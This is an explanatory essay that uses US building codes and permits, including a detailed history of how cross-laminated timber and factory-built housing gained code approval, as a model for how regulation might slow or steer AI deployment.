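# Building codes and permits as a model for how regulation paces AI deployment

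## How a new building or material gets approved

A building code is a set of legally binding rules for constructing and occupying buildings. In most of the United States, a builder may not start work until a public official has checked the drawings against the code, and nobody may move in until an inspector has checked the finished building. The rules exist mainly to stop buildings from burning or collapsing, but they also affect which materials and methods builders adopt, and how soon. This makes them a useful comparison for artificial intelligence (AI). Similar rules for AI systems might slow their spread, or they might change the form AI takes while leaving the speed much the same.

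Suppose that in 2025 a developer wants to build a five-storey apartment block in Raleigh, North Carolina, with floors made of a new structural panel that no code mentions.

### Who writes the code

The developer's rules began as a model code, a set of building rules written by a private or national body. A model code has no legal force until a state or city adopts it. *Building Codes and Housing* (Listokin and Hattis, 2005) traces the first American one to 1905, when an association of fire insurers published it. Three regional associations of building officials later wrote their own codes, and in 1994 they formed what became the International Code Council (ICC), a private nonprofit. Its International Building Code (IBC) covers apartment blocks and commercial buildings, and its International Residential Code covers houses for one or two families. Despite the names, few places outside the United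 States use either code.

The International Code Council (ICC) issues a new edition every three years, an interval called the code cycle. Anyone may propose a change. According to *Code Development*, a guide from the National Association of Home Builders, a trade group, committees consider half of the codes in the first year and the other half in the second, and hear each proposal twice. In the third year, a public hearing covers all of the codes, followed by an online vote. According to the ICC's *Ask Me Anything* (2025), each speaker at the committee hearings gets two minutes, plus one for rebuttal, and a simple majority of the committee decides. Committee members include builders, manufacturers, designers, insurers and code enforcers.

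After that, only government members vote. Most are local code officials, though a mayor or a city's environmental staff can qualify. The International Code Council gives them the final vote chiefly because they have no money at stake. The energy code is an exception, because private interests now share the final vote on it. In the 2019 cycle, according to the Council's *ICC Code Development Process by the Numbers*, only 2,261 of 15,362 eligible representatives voted. They cast 367,345 votes on 1,341 changes, or about 160 votes each. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubts that anyone can study so many proposals properly, and adds that most voters have no training in engineering or architecture.

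Industry still has influence. California YIMBY's *Shining a Light on the Black Box of Building Codes* (2026), a housing campaign's summary of research by Jesse Zwick at UCLA, reports a side agreement that gives home builders four of the eleven seats on the residential committees. Zwick also argues that code officials risk their careers over a safety lapse but not by raising costs, so rules accumulate and are seldom removed. Before the online vote of May 2026, the home builders sent voters a guide with a recommendation on each proposal that mattered to them. Afterwards, NAHB's *2027 Building Codes Finalized* (2026) put the association's success rate at 85%. That figure is self-reported and presumably includes proposals that would have failed without the builders' opposition, so it shows an effective lobby but not necessarily a captured process.

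### From model code to law

Every state has adopted at least one ICC code in some form, but states choose which edition, when, and with what amendments. For example, the Residential Code has required fire sprinklers in new houses since 2009. According to the Cato Institute, only California and Maryland mandate them statewide, and 29 states forbid local governments to require them.

Adoption also takes time. Maryland allows itself 18 months to adopt each new edition and gives its localities another 12 to amend it, according to the International Code Council's *Code Adoption for FEMAs BRIC Program FY20*. Other states are slower. The State of Oklahoma's *International Building Code Adoptions* shows that the 2009 edition was in force there from late 2012 to late 2015, and that the 2018 edition took effect in September 2021. Nationally, 21% of jurisdictions and 38% of the population were under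 current codes in 2025, according to Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) figures in the Association of State Floodplain Managers' *2025 Building Code Adoption Tracking Fact Sheets Released* (2025). These figures somewhat overstate the lag, because FEMA's *2025 Building Code Adoption Tracking Overview* (2025) counts a place as current only if it uses the 2021 or 2024 edition and has not weakened the provisions on floods, wind and earthquakes.

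North Carolina, where the imaginary developer is building, is among the states slow to adopt new codes. Its "2018" building code is based on the 2015 IBC and took effect in January 2019, according to the North Carolina Office of the State Fire Marshal's *Codes*. The replacement code was due in January 2025. The legislature first delayed it by six months and then made it conditional on steps that included setting up a new council, as the fire marshal told local officials in *Update Regarding the Effective Date*. The earliest possible date became July 2026. In 2025 the developer therefore designs to a model text that is ten years old, and even if the ICC had accepted the new panel in 2021, the code in force in Raleigh would not yet reflect that.

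Some states now want more time between code updates. NAHB's *Connecticut Moves Toward 6-Year Building Code Cycle in Possible Trend* (2026) describes a law that lets Connecticut skip from the 2024 model codes to the 2030 ones, with a report on the effects due by January 2029. In 2025, California went further and barred changes to its residential codes until June 2031, with exceptions for emergencies and wildfire, and stopped cities from amending theirs (NAHB, *California Tackles Housing Costs with Building Code Freeze, Permitting Reforms*, 2025). North Carolina's legislature had already frozen key sections of its code until 2031, some of which date from 2009 (Boraks, *North Carolina lawmakers override veto of bill that delays building code updates*, 2023).

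Builders in Connecticut argued that a six-year cycle lets everyone gain practical experience with one set of rules before the next arrives. The Cato Institute makes a similar case, noting that when work on the 2027 codes began, no jurisdiction had yet adopted the 2024 ones. The New Buildings Institute's *The False Economy of Weaker Energy Codes* objects that California's freeze will keep its energy code from keeping up with new technology as it reaches the market. Both may be right. A freeze protects methods the code already accepts, because no new requirement can rule them out, but it also excludes methods the code does not yet mention, unless they can be approved another way.

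### From drawings to occupancy

Once the applicable code is settled, the developer applies to the local building department for a permit and submits drawings. Officials check the drawings against the code, a step called plan review, and issue the permit if they are satisfied. Inspectors then visit during construction, typically before new work covers what they need to check. If the finished building passes, the department issues a certificate of occupancy, the final permission to use it.

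Each of these steps is an approval gate, where a project can't continue until someone with authority approves it. A refusal costs more the later it comes. If the reviewer rejects the panel at plan review, the developer loses some design fees and time. If an inspector rejects it after the floors are in, the developer has to tear out work. Without a certificate of occupancy, a finished building stands empty while the loan accrues interest. A cautious developer wants the panel approved before pouring the foundation, and how long that takes varies a lot from city to city.

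The panel makes plan review awkward for the official too. The official can check an ordinary concrete floor against the relevant section of the code, but no section covers the panel.

### Three ways in for something new

One way to get a new building or material approved is to change the code. The International Code Council's *CP#28-05* (2005), the rulebook for code changes, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a change. That person must supply the exact wording, technical evidence, a reason the present text falls short and a statement of the effect on construction cost. A new material usually also needs a technical standard, which the ICC will not consider until at least a consensus draft exists. The standard cannot have the effect of requiring a proprietary product. A manufacturer who pays for years of tests and hearings may therefore end up opening the market to competitors, which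 is one reason trade associations often do this work.

The cost of a code change is mostly for tests, expert time and attendance at hearings, and no one publishes a typical figure. A proposal from the start of the 2024–2026 cycle reaches print in the 2027 edition, and Maryland's timetable can then add as much as two and a half years. A change would reasonably take four or five years in a state that adopts new editions promptly, and it could take ten in a state with a code freeze. The ICC can publish rules early in special cases, as it did with the battery fire rules of its 2027 fire code, but states and cities still had to adopt them. The IBC's current rules for mass timber, which consists of large structural panels and beams made of joined wood layers, came from a code change.

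A manufacturer that wants approval sooner can seek an evaluation report, in which an accredited body states that a product meets the code. The best-known issuer is ICC-ES, the ICC's own evaluation service, whose competitors include the testing company Intertek. The manufacturer again carries the burden of proof and pays the fees. Intertek's *Frequently Asked Questions about Code Evaluations* lists the requirements, which are tests from accredited laboratories, a review by engineers who did not run the tests, and continuing inspections to check that the product delivered to the site matches the one tested. If the code does not cover the product, someone must first draw up acceptance criteria, in effect an agreed list of tests and pass marks, which an ICC-ES committee considers at public hearings three times a year.

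Neither ICC-ES nor Intertek publishes a price. ICC-ES quotes on request and concedes, in *The Evaluation Process*, that some applicants find the procedure "complex and demanding". Intertek says its report is typically ready when testing and certification are complete. If nobody has written the criteria yet, the wait can be years. Manufacturers want a report because they can use it in thousands of jurisdictions. It does not bind local officials, who may rely on it or ask for more, but it leaves them much less to work out alone.

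If the developer in Raleigh has neither a code change nor a report, the remaining route is an alternative-methods approval, in which the local official permits something the code does not mention on proof that it is equivalent. The usual basis in the IBC is section 104.11. The permit applicant must supply the proof, usually engineering analysis and fire or load tests, and pay for all of it on a single building. There is no standard price or timetable, and approval in Raleigh does not oblige the official in Charlotte to agree. Still, it is the only one of these routes that can work within the life of one project, and it is not limited to unusual materials. While North Carolina's new code was on hold, builders could ask to follow it as an alternative method, according to *House Bill 47 Delays Effective Date for North Carolina’s New Building Code*, a note by the law firm Ward and Smith.

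### Prescriptive and performance-based codes

The panel is hard to approve partly because of how the rules are written. A prescriptive code specifies materials and dimensions, such as the size and spacing of floor joists. A performance-based code specifies what a building must achieve, such as a floor that carries a given load and withstands fire for a given time, and leaves the method open. A new panel is illegal under purely prescriptive rules until someone amends the code, while performance-based rules allow it as soon as someone proves that it meets the requirements.

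The Scholars Strategy Network's *How US Building Codes Do and Should Shape Cities* says that performance-based codes encourage innovation and may save a lot of money, but that demonstrating compliance can be too expensive for people of modest means. A small builder can follow a table of joist sizes for free, while a large firm can spread the cost of a fire test over many buildings. Moving to performance-based rules on the European model, as Zwick recommends, would probably help new methods and favour the bigger companies that sell them. American codes are largely prescriptive, but the alternative-methods clause allows some performance-based approval.

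### Slowing and steering

The system affects the use of a new building method through what the code allows, how long approvals take, and who pays if the building fails. Each can hold a method back on its own. A panel may be legal and still lose out because its permits take months longer, or because an insurer or lender fears a lawsuit.

The approval process can slow adoption, steer it, or do both. *Slowing* means that adoption comes later than it otherwise would, as when Raleigh takes two extra years to accept the panel. *Steering* means that adoption takes a different form. If Raleigh accepts the panel at once, but only under a layer of fireproof board, the panel that spreads through the state will be a covered one. Steering can also speed a technology up. The National Research Council's *The Role of Public Agencies in Fostering New Technology and Innovation* (1992) observes that new regulations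 can create a market, and gives earthquake safety devices and household smoke detectors as examples.

Slowing is the harder of the two to prove, because technologies often spread slowly for other reasons. Listokin and Hattis criticize many studies for assuming that builders would adopt any cheaper method if the code allowed it. In practice, builders may not have heard of the method, may lack the skills to use it, may prefer their usual methods, or may expect buyers to dislike it. A method that arrives late in a strictly regulated city might therefore have arrived late under a looser code too.

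Potter (2026) notes in *How Do Building Codes Affect the Price of Housing?* that virtually every American jurisdiction has an exhaustive list of requirements that any building must meet, and a building is forbidden until an official permits it. Most software needs no such permission. A company can generally put a program on the market without asking anyone, and regulators or courts step in afterwards if it does harm, though software in medical devices and driverless cars is among the exceptions. If AI were regulated like buildings, developers would need approval before release, and delays would hurt them instead of whoever wants to stop a release.

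The evidence from construction comes from case histories, statistical comparisons, surveys, permit records, and court and insurance records on mass timber, factory-built housing and 3D-printed houses. The material on AI covers fields where AI systems or their data centres already need a permit, the first government reviews of advanced models, and arguments about what wider rules would do.

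## How mass timber got into the codes

Cross-laminated timber (CLT) made tall wooden buildings practical. A factory glues layers of boards together, each at right angles to the one below, to make a panel up to 18 metres long that can serve as a floor or a load-bearing wall. Like the imaginary panel in Raleigh, CLT was once a structural product that no American code mentioned. Its route into the codes is well documented, but mostly by staff of the wood industry, which ran the campaign to get it there. Their accounts are more reliable for dates than for judgments of CLT's merits.

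### From Austria to the 2015 code

Ebner (2021), in *The real CLT boom is still to come*, writes that CLT was invented in the early 1990s, probably in Germany, and that industrial production began in Austria at the end of that decade. At first, makers often had to sell a whole building project to find a use for their panels, and CLT became established only around 2010. By then London had a nine-storey apartment block, completed in 2008, with eight storeys of CLT.

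American builders first needed a standard defining a CLT panel. The first North American one, PRG 320, existed by 2012. That year the American Wood Council, the trade association of wood manufacturers, asked the ICC to admit CLT to "heavy timber" construction, a category that had long covered old mills with thick posts and beams. The ICC agreed. According to Koch, Hunter and Amini's *Review of the Code Development Efforts for Tall Mass Timber Buildings*, the term "cross-laminated timber" first appeared in the 2015 edition of the IBC.

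Builders could now use CLT without special permission, but only within the old heavy timber limits of 85 feet (26 metres), with six storeys for offices and five for apartments. This permission spread slowly. North Carolina did not move to the 2015 edition until January 2019, seven years after the proposal.

### The refusal of 2015

In 2015 the American Wood Council proposed allowing timber apartment blocks and hotels of up to nine storeys and 100 feet. Richardson (2015) modelled the proposal, *G165-15*, on a rule that already allowed light steel frames to reach that height. The steel frames had to withstand fire for one hour, while the timber ones would have to withstand it for two. The timber buildings would also need gypsum board (fire-resistant plasterboard) over the wood inside and 50 feet of clear space around them.

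The ICC's committee rejected the proposal. It objected that a taller wooden building adds fuel to a fire, found several clauses unclear, and could not tell how much testing the walls and floors had undergone. A revised version failed in an online vote, 312 to 43. One proponent had told the trade magazine ENR, in *Heavy timber proponents push for 100 foot tall wood structures*, that he expected to lose and saw a better chance for the 2021 code, after some fire testing.

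Testimony from rival material industries and some fire officials also hurt the proposal, according to *Research and Testing Lead to Historic Code Change* (Stegner and Fotheringham, 2022), an account co-written by a Wood Council employee. But the proposal did lack evidence. Stephen DiGiovanni, a fire protection engineer for Clark County, Nevada, who had tried to rescue it with stricter wording, later told BuildingGreen, in *"Tall Wood" Now Code Approved*, that the first attempt suffered from "a lack of scientific data and justification".

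The research supports him. A 2016 literature review covered 41 fire tests of rooms, of which 21 used mass timber and only six measured how fast the fire released heat. The most extensive CLT series burned rooms of about 16 square metres, smaller than any normal apartment. One bare CLT wall made little difference in those rooms, but two bare walls produced a second flashover, which firefighters had reason to worry about on a ninth floor. Flashover, the moment when everything in a room is alight, can happen again when the glue between the layers fails, the charred outer layer falls off, and fresh wood catches fire.

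### Five fires in Maryland

The Wood Council had asked the ICC's board for a special committee in July 2015, while the nine-storey proposal was still under consideration. The board created the Ad Hoc Committee on Tall Wood Buildings that December and confirmed its members in March 2016, with DiGiovanni as chair. Building and fire officials, architects and engineers sat beside representatives of the wood, steel, masonry and gypsum industries. Susan Jones, an architect on the committee, thought this mix was essential because officials had to see that the wood industry was not running the committee. One of the committee's goals was that a building should not collapse even if a fire burned up everything inside and the sprinklers never came on.

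To check this, the committee planned five fires, which federal researchers ran in May and June 2017 at a government fire laboratory in Beltsville, Maryland. *Compartment Fire Testing of a Two-Story Mass Timber Building* (Zelinka, Hasburgh and colleagues, 2018) describes a CLT structure with a corridor, a stairwell and a one-bedroom apartment on each floor, measuring 9.1 by 9.1 metres. Every fire had the same fuel load and started in a kitchen cabinet. The researchers varied how much wood was bare and whether sprinklers ran. They measured temperatures in the rooms and inside the panels, smoke and gases, the heat reaching the corridor, and how fast the fire released heat.

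The first three tests had no sprinklers. In the first, gypsum board covered all the timber. The living room reached flashover after 13 minutes, and the fire ran for three hours without significantly charring the wood behind the boards. In the second test, 30% of the living room and bedroom ceilings was bare, and in the third, one wall was bare in each room. Both lasted four hours. Once the furniture had burned away, the bare wood went out by itself because a layer of char protected the wood underneath.

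The third test had the most problems. Flames got past the apartment's 20-minute-rated door after 13 minutes, possibly because its automatic closer was not attached and there were gaps around the frame. At about 100 minutes, part of the outer CLT layer came loose and the fire flared up again at that spot. The team also lost the first 21 minutes of heat-release data because of a fault.

The last two tests left all the timber in the living room and bedroom bare but used sprinklers at half the normal minimum water flow. In the fourth, a sprinkler opened after two and a half minutes and the fire never grew. In the fifth, the team held the water back for 23 minutes to imitate a broken system, and the sprinklers still controlled the fire quickly.

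The results supported the committee's plans, but the team burned each arrangement only once and never burned an apartment full of bare wood without sprinklers. In a separate programme that came closer to that case, Su, Lafrance and colleagues built six CLT rooms with real contents, and the results were worse. *Tall Wood Buildings in the 2021 IBC* (Breneman, Timmers and Richardson, 2022) reports that fires in some of the rooms with a lot of bare wood did not die out, because the glue failed and pieces of the panels fell to the floor.

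The Maryland panels used glue that could fail in the same way, and their fires still burned out, but the fire officials on the committee wanted more assurance. The Wood Council commissioned three more tests, in which panels with the old glue failed again and panels with a more heat-resistant glue held up. The body that maintains PRG 320 then required every manufacturer's glue to pass a four-hour fire test.

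Framework, a 12-storey building in Portland, Oregon, had its own fire tests. DiGiovanni told ENR, in *Mass-Timber Furnished Apartments Fare Well in Fire Tests*, that those tests produced similar results but "were proprietary and specific". The committee's tests were generic, so any builder could rely on them.

### From test results to rules

In January 2018 the committee submitted 14 proposals, built around three new types of construction.

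| | Type IV-A | Type IV-B | Type IV-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum height | 270 ft (82 m) | 180 ft (55 m) | 85 ft (26 m) |
| Maximum storeys, offices | 18 | 12 | 9 |
| Maximum storeys, apartments | 18 | 12 | 8 |
| Fire resistance of main frame | 3 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Bare wood allowed, 2021 edition | None | Ceilings up to 20% of floor area, or walls up to 40% | Most of the interior |
| Bare wood allowed, 2024 edition | None | Ceilings up to 100% of floor area | Most of the interior |

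The limits on bare wood in Type IV-B come from the experiments. The bare ceiling in the second test equalled 20% of the apartment's floor area, and the bare walls in the third equalled 40%. Bare surfaces must also be at least 15 feet apart so that they do not heat each other. In the earlier small rooms that reached a second flashover, facing bare walls were only 8 feet apart. Only the sprinklered tests covered Type IV-C, which keeps the old 85-foot height limit but allows more storeys and about a quarter more floor area.

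The covering rule goes beyond the tests. Where the code requires covering on IV-A and IV-B timber, the covering must supply at least two-thirds of the required fire resistance, and each layer of thick gypsum board counts for 40 minutes. A frame with a three-hour rating therefore needs three layers, one more than the first test used.

The height limits rest on judgment, because a fire in a two-storey structure can't show that 18 storeys are safe and 19 are not. The committee seems to have worked from the existing categories. Type IV-B has the same limits as steel and concrete frames with a two-hour rating, and Type IV-A's are one and a half times as high. A steel or concrete frame with a three-hour rating has no height limit.

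At the first hearing, in April 2018, some fire officials called 270 feet excessive because their ladders could not rescue people above the 12th floor. The committee's supporters replied that the timber buildings would resist fire better than steel or concrete ones of the same height. The Wood Council's former president recalled that, before the October hearing in Richmond, Virginia, the steel and concrete industries bought billboards along the road from the airport. All 14 proposals passed the online vote that ended on 14 December 2018. Three more, on inspections and protecting the joints between timbers, passed in 2019.

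The 20% ceiling limit lasted for one edition. Koch and colleagues call it conservative because the panels in Maryland did not have the newer glue. Brandon, Sjöström and colleagues (2020), in *Fire Safe implementation of visible mass timber in tall buildings*, burned five more rooms in Sweden, using panels made to the new standard and an area of bare wood up to twice the floor area. The fires did not flare up again. Former committee members then proposed allowing fully bare ceilings in Type IV-B, and the ICC adopted the change in the 2024 edition.

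### Adoption by the states

On 8 August 2018, four months after the first hearing and four months before the final national vote, Oregon's Building Codes Division issued a "statewide alternate method" based on the committee's tall wood provisions. This is an alternative-methods approval that covers the whole state instead of one building. The division's *Cross-Laminated Timber Seismic Force-Resisting Systems* (2015), an early example, says that local officials "shall approve" anything such a method covers.

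Other places moved ahead of their normal schedules. By early 2022, according to Breneman and colleagues, Washington, California, Utah, Virginia and Maine had adopted the provisions, as had Denver and Austin. Some wrote them into the existing state code, while Denver put them in an appendix and Virginia referred to the 2021 edition, according to STRUCTURE magazine (2021). WoodWorks' *Status of Building Code Allowances for Tall Mass Timber in the IBC* (2026), a list kept by an industry group that advises designers for free, included 38 states in April 2026. Oklahoma, Florida and Arizona were among the twelve missing, though some cities in such states have adopted the provisions on their own.

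A state can be on this list before its rules are in force. North Carolina is included, though its new code could not take effect before July 2026.

WoodWorks also counts projects, including those still in design, many of which will never be built. The total was 664 in autumn 2019, according to Timberbiz, 1,169 in June 2021, according to the U.S. Forest Service, and 2,115 in March 2024, according to WoodWorks' *Mapping Mass Timber*. IWF Atlanta's *2025 Was a 'Pivotal' Year for Mass Timber Construction* reports an estimate of more than 2,500 at the end of 2025, from an analyst at a mass timber manufacturer. The analyst describes steady growth of 20% a year, but the counts work out to about 38% a year up to mid-2021, 24% a year from then to March 2024, and perhaps 10% a year after that.

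### Where eight years went

The table below follows the tall wood rules from the first proposal to legal use in a typical state. It assumes the state took two and a half years to adopt the 2021 edition, as Maryland's timetable allows. That assumption fits the record, since six states had the rules by early 2022 and 38 by April 2026.

| Stage | Dates | Years | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal and refusal | Early 2015 to early 2016 | 1 | Missing evidence |
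| Committee, fire tests, drafting | Early 2016 to January 2018 | 2 | Missing evidence |
| Hearings and votes | 2018 | 1 | Procedure |
| Wait for the new edition | End of 2018 to late 2020 | 2 | Procedure |
| State adoption | Late 2020 to mid-2023 | 2.5 | Procedure |

The total is about eight and a half years, of which about three were due to missing evidence and five and a half to procedure and adoption. Oregon took three and a half years to complete the same process, so a state willing to act as soon as the evidence existed could save about five years. In North Carolina the wait will have been at least eleven years.

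The split is rougher than the table suggests. The five fires themselves took less than six weeks. The committee had two years because the ICC's next deadline for proposals was January 2018, so having the data in 2016 would not have brought the rules forward. Stegner and Fotheringham point out that the older regional code bodies held two or three rounds of changes per edition, so a sponsor could revise a rejected proposal and resubmit it within the same cycle. Under the ICC's procedure at the time, the sponsor had to wait three years. But some of the procedural time was probably useful. Officials who had voted 312 to 43 against nine storeys approved 18 storeys three years later, after studying test results and visiting building sites.

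### Would mass timber have come late anyway?

The old height limits made no difference to most mass timber projects. In early 2022, the United States had more than 1,300 such projects built, under way or in design, according to BNP Media's *2021 IBC*, an industry-sponsored course for architects. Just over 160 exceeded the 2018 code's height limits. About seven in eight would have been legal under that code, so if builders were slow to take up those projects, it was for some other reason.

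Tall timber was also rare outside the United States. Building Design+Construction's *Tall mass timber buildings number 139 worldwide* (2022) reports an audit that found only 66 completed buildings of eight storeys or more worldwide. Europe had decades of experience with CLT, and Ebner's account of its early years there is mostly about the difficulty of finding customers. In the United States, only six tall projects were built or under construction in early 2022, more than three years after Oregon opened its route. The slowdown in the project counts also suggests that codes were not the only obstacle, since it came while most states were legalising tall timber. High costs, scarce suppliers or inexperienced contractors could each explain part of the slowdown.

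However, supply and skills depend partly on the code, because a company is unlikely to build a factory for panels that officials may reject. The U.S. Forest Service's *Scaling mass timber* counts 13 new American mass timber plants since 2015, the year the IBC first recognised CLT. North American production rose from 158,000 cubic metres in 2019 to 393,000 in 2023. If the 2015 proposal had passed, some of those plants might have opened sooner, and costs might have fallen sooner.

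A single case history can show the order of events, who objected and why, and how long each stage lasted. It can't show how many buildings the delay prevented, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the nine-storey rule had passed. My best estimate is that the codes delayed tall timber buildings by several years in most states, that this affected few buildings, and that the effect on mass timber below the old limits was slight after 2015.

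### The form that won approval

The codes had a much clearer effect on what a tall timber building looks like. Architects tend to want the wood visible, but the rules allow less exposed wood in taller buildings. A building with bare wood walls and ceilings can be at most 85 feet tall, while an 18-storey building must have all its wood covered with gypsum board, which adds cost and weight and removes much of the visual appeal.

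Above 12 storeys or 180 feet, the stair and lift shafts must be of noncombustible material, so the tallest mass timber towers are partly concrete or steel. Oregon's 2018 method went further and called for concrete, steel or masonry in the upright parts that resist earthquakes, according to ENR's *Oregon Code Officials First To Approve Hybrid Mass Timber Buildings*. The new glue requirement applies to all CLT made to the current standard, including panels for a two-storey school.

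Other rules cover construction and maintenance. Once construction passes six storeys, crews must normally have some of the protective covering in place on floors more than four levels below the one they are working on. Timber buildings of Types IV-A and IV-B need a second connection to the water mains if they are taller than 120 feet, while other buildings need one only if they are taller than 420 feet. The 2019 changes added special inspections, which specialists carry out during construction in addition to the city's own visits. After the building opens, its owner must keep a record of the protective covering, inspect the covering every year and repair any damage.

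Developers can still ask for individual approval to go beyond the limits. One example is Ascent, a Milwaukee tower completed in July 2022, which has 19 storeys of timber on a six-storey concrete base, with concrete cores. Most will find it easier to follow the standard types, which still differ from state to state. Of the 38 states on the WoodWorks list, ten have the 2024 provisions and the other 28 are listed under the 2021 version. Unless those 28 have amended it, a 12-storey timber building there must still have most of its ceilings covered, under a limit based on panels with the old glue.

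## Factory-built housing and the rules that helped or hindered it

Once the model code accepted mass timber, a developer could use it one building at a time. A house factory is harder to accommodate because it saves money only by producing similar homes in volume, and those homes have to be legal in every town that receives them. American factory-built housing comes in two legal kinds. *Modular* homes follow the state and local codes of the place where they are installed. *Manufactured* homes, often still called mobile homes, have followed a single federal code since 1976.

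### Many towns, many codes

In 1968 a national commission surveyed local governments and found that 46% had a building code, according to Listokin and Hattis. A later survey of cities with more than 10,000 people found that 97% had one. The places with the most customers therefore had codes, and those codes differed. A factory has to spread its development costs over a large market, and if neighbouring towns require different walls, it can't make enough of any one wall to keep it cheap. In surveys from the late 1960s, home manufacturers named the diversity of local codes as their main obstacle.

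Manufacturers had an obvious reason to blame others for weak sales, but some of the resistance they described was real. Plumbers fought plastic pipe because it was quicker to install, and some local codes banned it.

### Operation Breakthrough

George Romney, a former car executive who ran the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), launched Operation Breakthrough in 1969 to bring mass production to housing. HUD chose 22 building systems and put up nearly 3,000 homes on nine demonstration sites. To get past local codes, HUD had federal scientists write performance criteria, which local officials agreed to accept at the sites. It also pressed states to pass laws that let one state agency approve a factory-built home for every town in the state.

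The next phase was meant to prove that the producers could build in volume, with federal subsidies for the buyers or tenants. HUD planned 25,000 subsidised homes, of which the producers had finished 18,000 by March 1976. By then the money had run out. President Nixon had frozen new housing subsidies in January 1973, and a deep slump in construction followed.

Breakthrough partly tested the idea that codes were holding factories back. HUD removed the code problem on the demonstration sites but still did not create an industry that could survive without subsidised demand. Producers had to deal with local codes elsewhere, so the programme did not test how factories would perform with a large market and one set of rules.

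### Approval in the factory

The state laws outlasted the programme. A modular home arrives with its walls closed, so a local inspector can't see the wiring or the framing. Under a typical state law, the manufacturer submits its designs to the state or to a private agency the state has approved. An inspector then checks the work on the production line, and each finished module gets a label. The local official accepts the label and inspects only the work done on site, such as the foundation and the connections between modules.

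Factory approval spares the manufacturer an argument with each town's inspector, but the home must still meet the code at its destination, so approval cuts the number of inspections more than the number of designs. Listokin and Hattis note that when a home crosses a state line, the inspector at the plant is often working to a different code from the one in force where the home is going, and that states have made compacts to deal with this. In 2022, for example, a plant selling apartment modules to Oklahoma and North Carolina would have designed to the 2018 model code for Oklahoma and the 2015 edition for North Carolina, with each state's amendments.

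### One code for mobile homes

In 1973 the mobile home industry shipped about as many homes every two days as Breakthrough built on all nine of its sites. The industry had grown this large partly because towns tried to keep mobile homes out. *Learning from the first (and only) manufactured housing boom* (Horwich 2025) describes research on this by the economists Elena Falcettoni, James Schmitz and Mark Wright. Many towns banned mobile homes from residential districts on the ground that they were not really homes. Having argued this, the towns could not easily apply their building codes to mobile homes.

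The industry then asked for regulation. Its trade association drew up standards for plumbing, heating and wiring, and persuaded state legislatures to make them law. By 1973, 44 states had done so. Companies could now use much the same designs at plants in different regions, and their suppliers had a reason to develop parts for a large market. Shipments rose from 103,700 homes in 1960 to 575,900 in 1972. Between 1960 and 1973, the price per square foot fell from about $18 to $6 in constant dollars, while comparable site-built houses became slightly more expensive.

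In *Mass Production of Houses in Factories in the United States*, Falcettoni, Schmitz and Wright (2024) report that mobile homes made up a third of all new single-family homes in the early 1970s. Some writers give figures above 50% because they divide mobile home shipments by the number of site-built houses instead of by the total.

The state laws were similar, but some states amended the industry's standard, and inspectors differed in how strictly they enforced the same text. A plant with customers in several states therefore had to make several versions or build everything to the toughest rules. HUD cites these costs as one reason for a federal code. The other was a growing number of deaths in mobile home fires.

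Congress passed the manufactured housing law in 1974, and HUD's code took effect in 1976. More than 800 of the roughly 1,000 commenters who wrote to HUD during the drafting wanted it to adopt the industry's existing standard. HUD declined because this would have left an outside body in charge of the rules, and instead wrote its own code based on that standard. The federal code overrides all state and local building codes for these homes. It also required every home to be inspected at the plant, where some states had made only spot checks.

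The code did well on safety. The fire death rate in mobile homes had been three times that in conventional houses, and the gap closed for homes built under the new rules. After Hurricane Andrew wrecked many manufactured homes in 1992, HUD tightened the wind rules. McFarlane, Li and Hollar (2021), in *Building Codes*, report that homes built to the 1994 standard did much better than older ones in the Florida hurricanes ten years later. All three work for HUD, but the comparison they cite comes from an inspection of storm damage. The single code also suited large producers. The two biggest were each building 60,000 homes in the late 1990s, which Listokin and Hattis think would have been impossible under differing local rules.

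### Why shipments collapsed

In 1973 the Department of Commerce forecast that the industry would ship between 750,000 and 850,000 homes in 1980. It shipped 221,600 that year and has not shipped more than 400,000 in any year since. In 2024 it shipped about 100,000.

In *Solving the Housing Crisis will Require Fighting Monopolies in Construction* (2020), James Schmitz, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, blames the federal code. He argues that conventional builders, through the National Association of Home Builders and with HUD's help, sabotaged cheaper factory-built housing. In his view, the code was stricter than necessary and applied to factories even in small towns and rural areas, where site builders often faced no code at all.

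Schmitz's main example is the chassis rule, which legally defined a manufactured home as one built on a permanent chassis, the steel frame on which a truck tows it to its site. Before the rule, buyers had often removed the frame and set the house on an ordinary foundation. Schmitz says the rule raised costs and associated the homes with trailer parks. It also gave towns a pretext to exclude the homes, and lenders a reason to finance them like cars, with short, expensive personal loans instead of mortgages.

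This theory doesn't fit the dates well. Before any factory had built a home under the federal code, shipments had already fallen 63% in two years, to 213,000 in 1975, and 40% of manufacturers had closed. Construction of conventional houses and apartments had also halved, in a recession that followed the oil shock. The code can therefore explain, at most, why the industry failed to recover. By 1979 conventional building was back to 85% of its earlier peak, while mobile homes were at 45% of theirs.

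The construction writer Brian Potter disputes the rest of the argument in *On Yglesias on Manufactured Homes*, pointing out that almost every state had mobile home standards before 1976, most of them based on the same document as the federal code. Schmitz's own later work supports this with a count of 44 states. The remaining disagreement is over how much worse the federal version was. Dealers at the time put the extra cost at about $500, or 4% of the price of a small home.

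Manufactured homes also kept their price advantage. Site-built houses cost almost twice as much per square foot as mobile homes in 1973, according to Schmitz and colleagues. In 2007, according to figures in Schmitz's 2020 essay, they cost 2.7 times as much as a single-section manufactured home. The homes compared differ in size and quality, but if the code had priced factories out of the market, the ratio should have fallen.

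The chassis rule also fits the timing poorly. Factories went on supplying homes with removable frames for years, and HUD did not clearly forbid the practice until August 1986. Towns had excluded mobile homes long before the rule existed, and they became more welcoming after it. In 1970, 38% of communities in a planners' survey allowed the homes on individual lots outside parks, and by 1985, 60% did. Potter thinks towns can discriminate against manufactured homes even without the steel frame, because the homes have different paperwork from other houses.

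Lending explains more of the industry's booms and busts than the federal code does. In the early 1970s, lenders competing for mobile home loans failed to check whether borrowers could pay. Many couldn't when the recession came, and in the first half of 1975 lenders were repossessing 10,000 to 20,000 homes a month. Those homes competed with new ones, while the surviving lenders became much stricter. The same thing happened in the 1990s. The number of specialist lenders more than doubled in five years and shipments boomed, then repossessions reached 80,000 to 100,000 a year and the industry shrank by more than half. The federal code was in force throughout that boom and bust, so its presence alone can't explain either.

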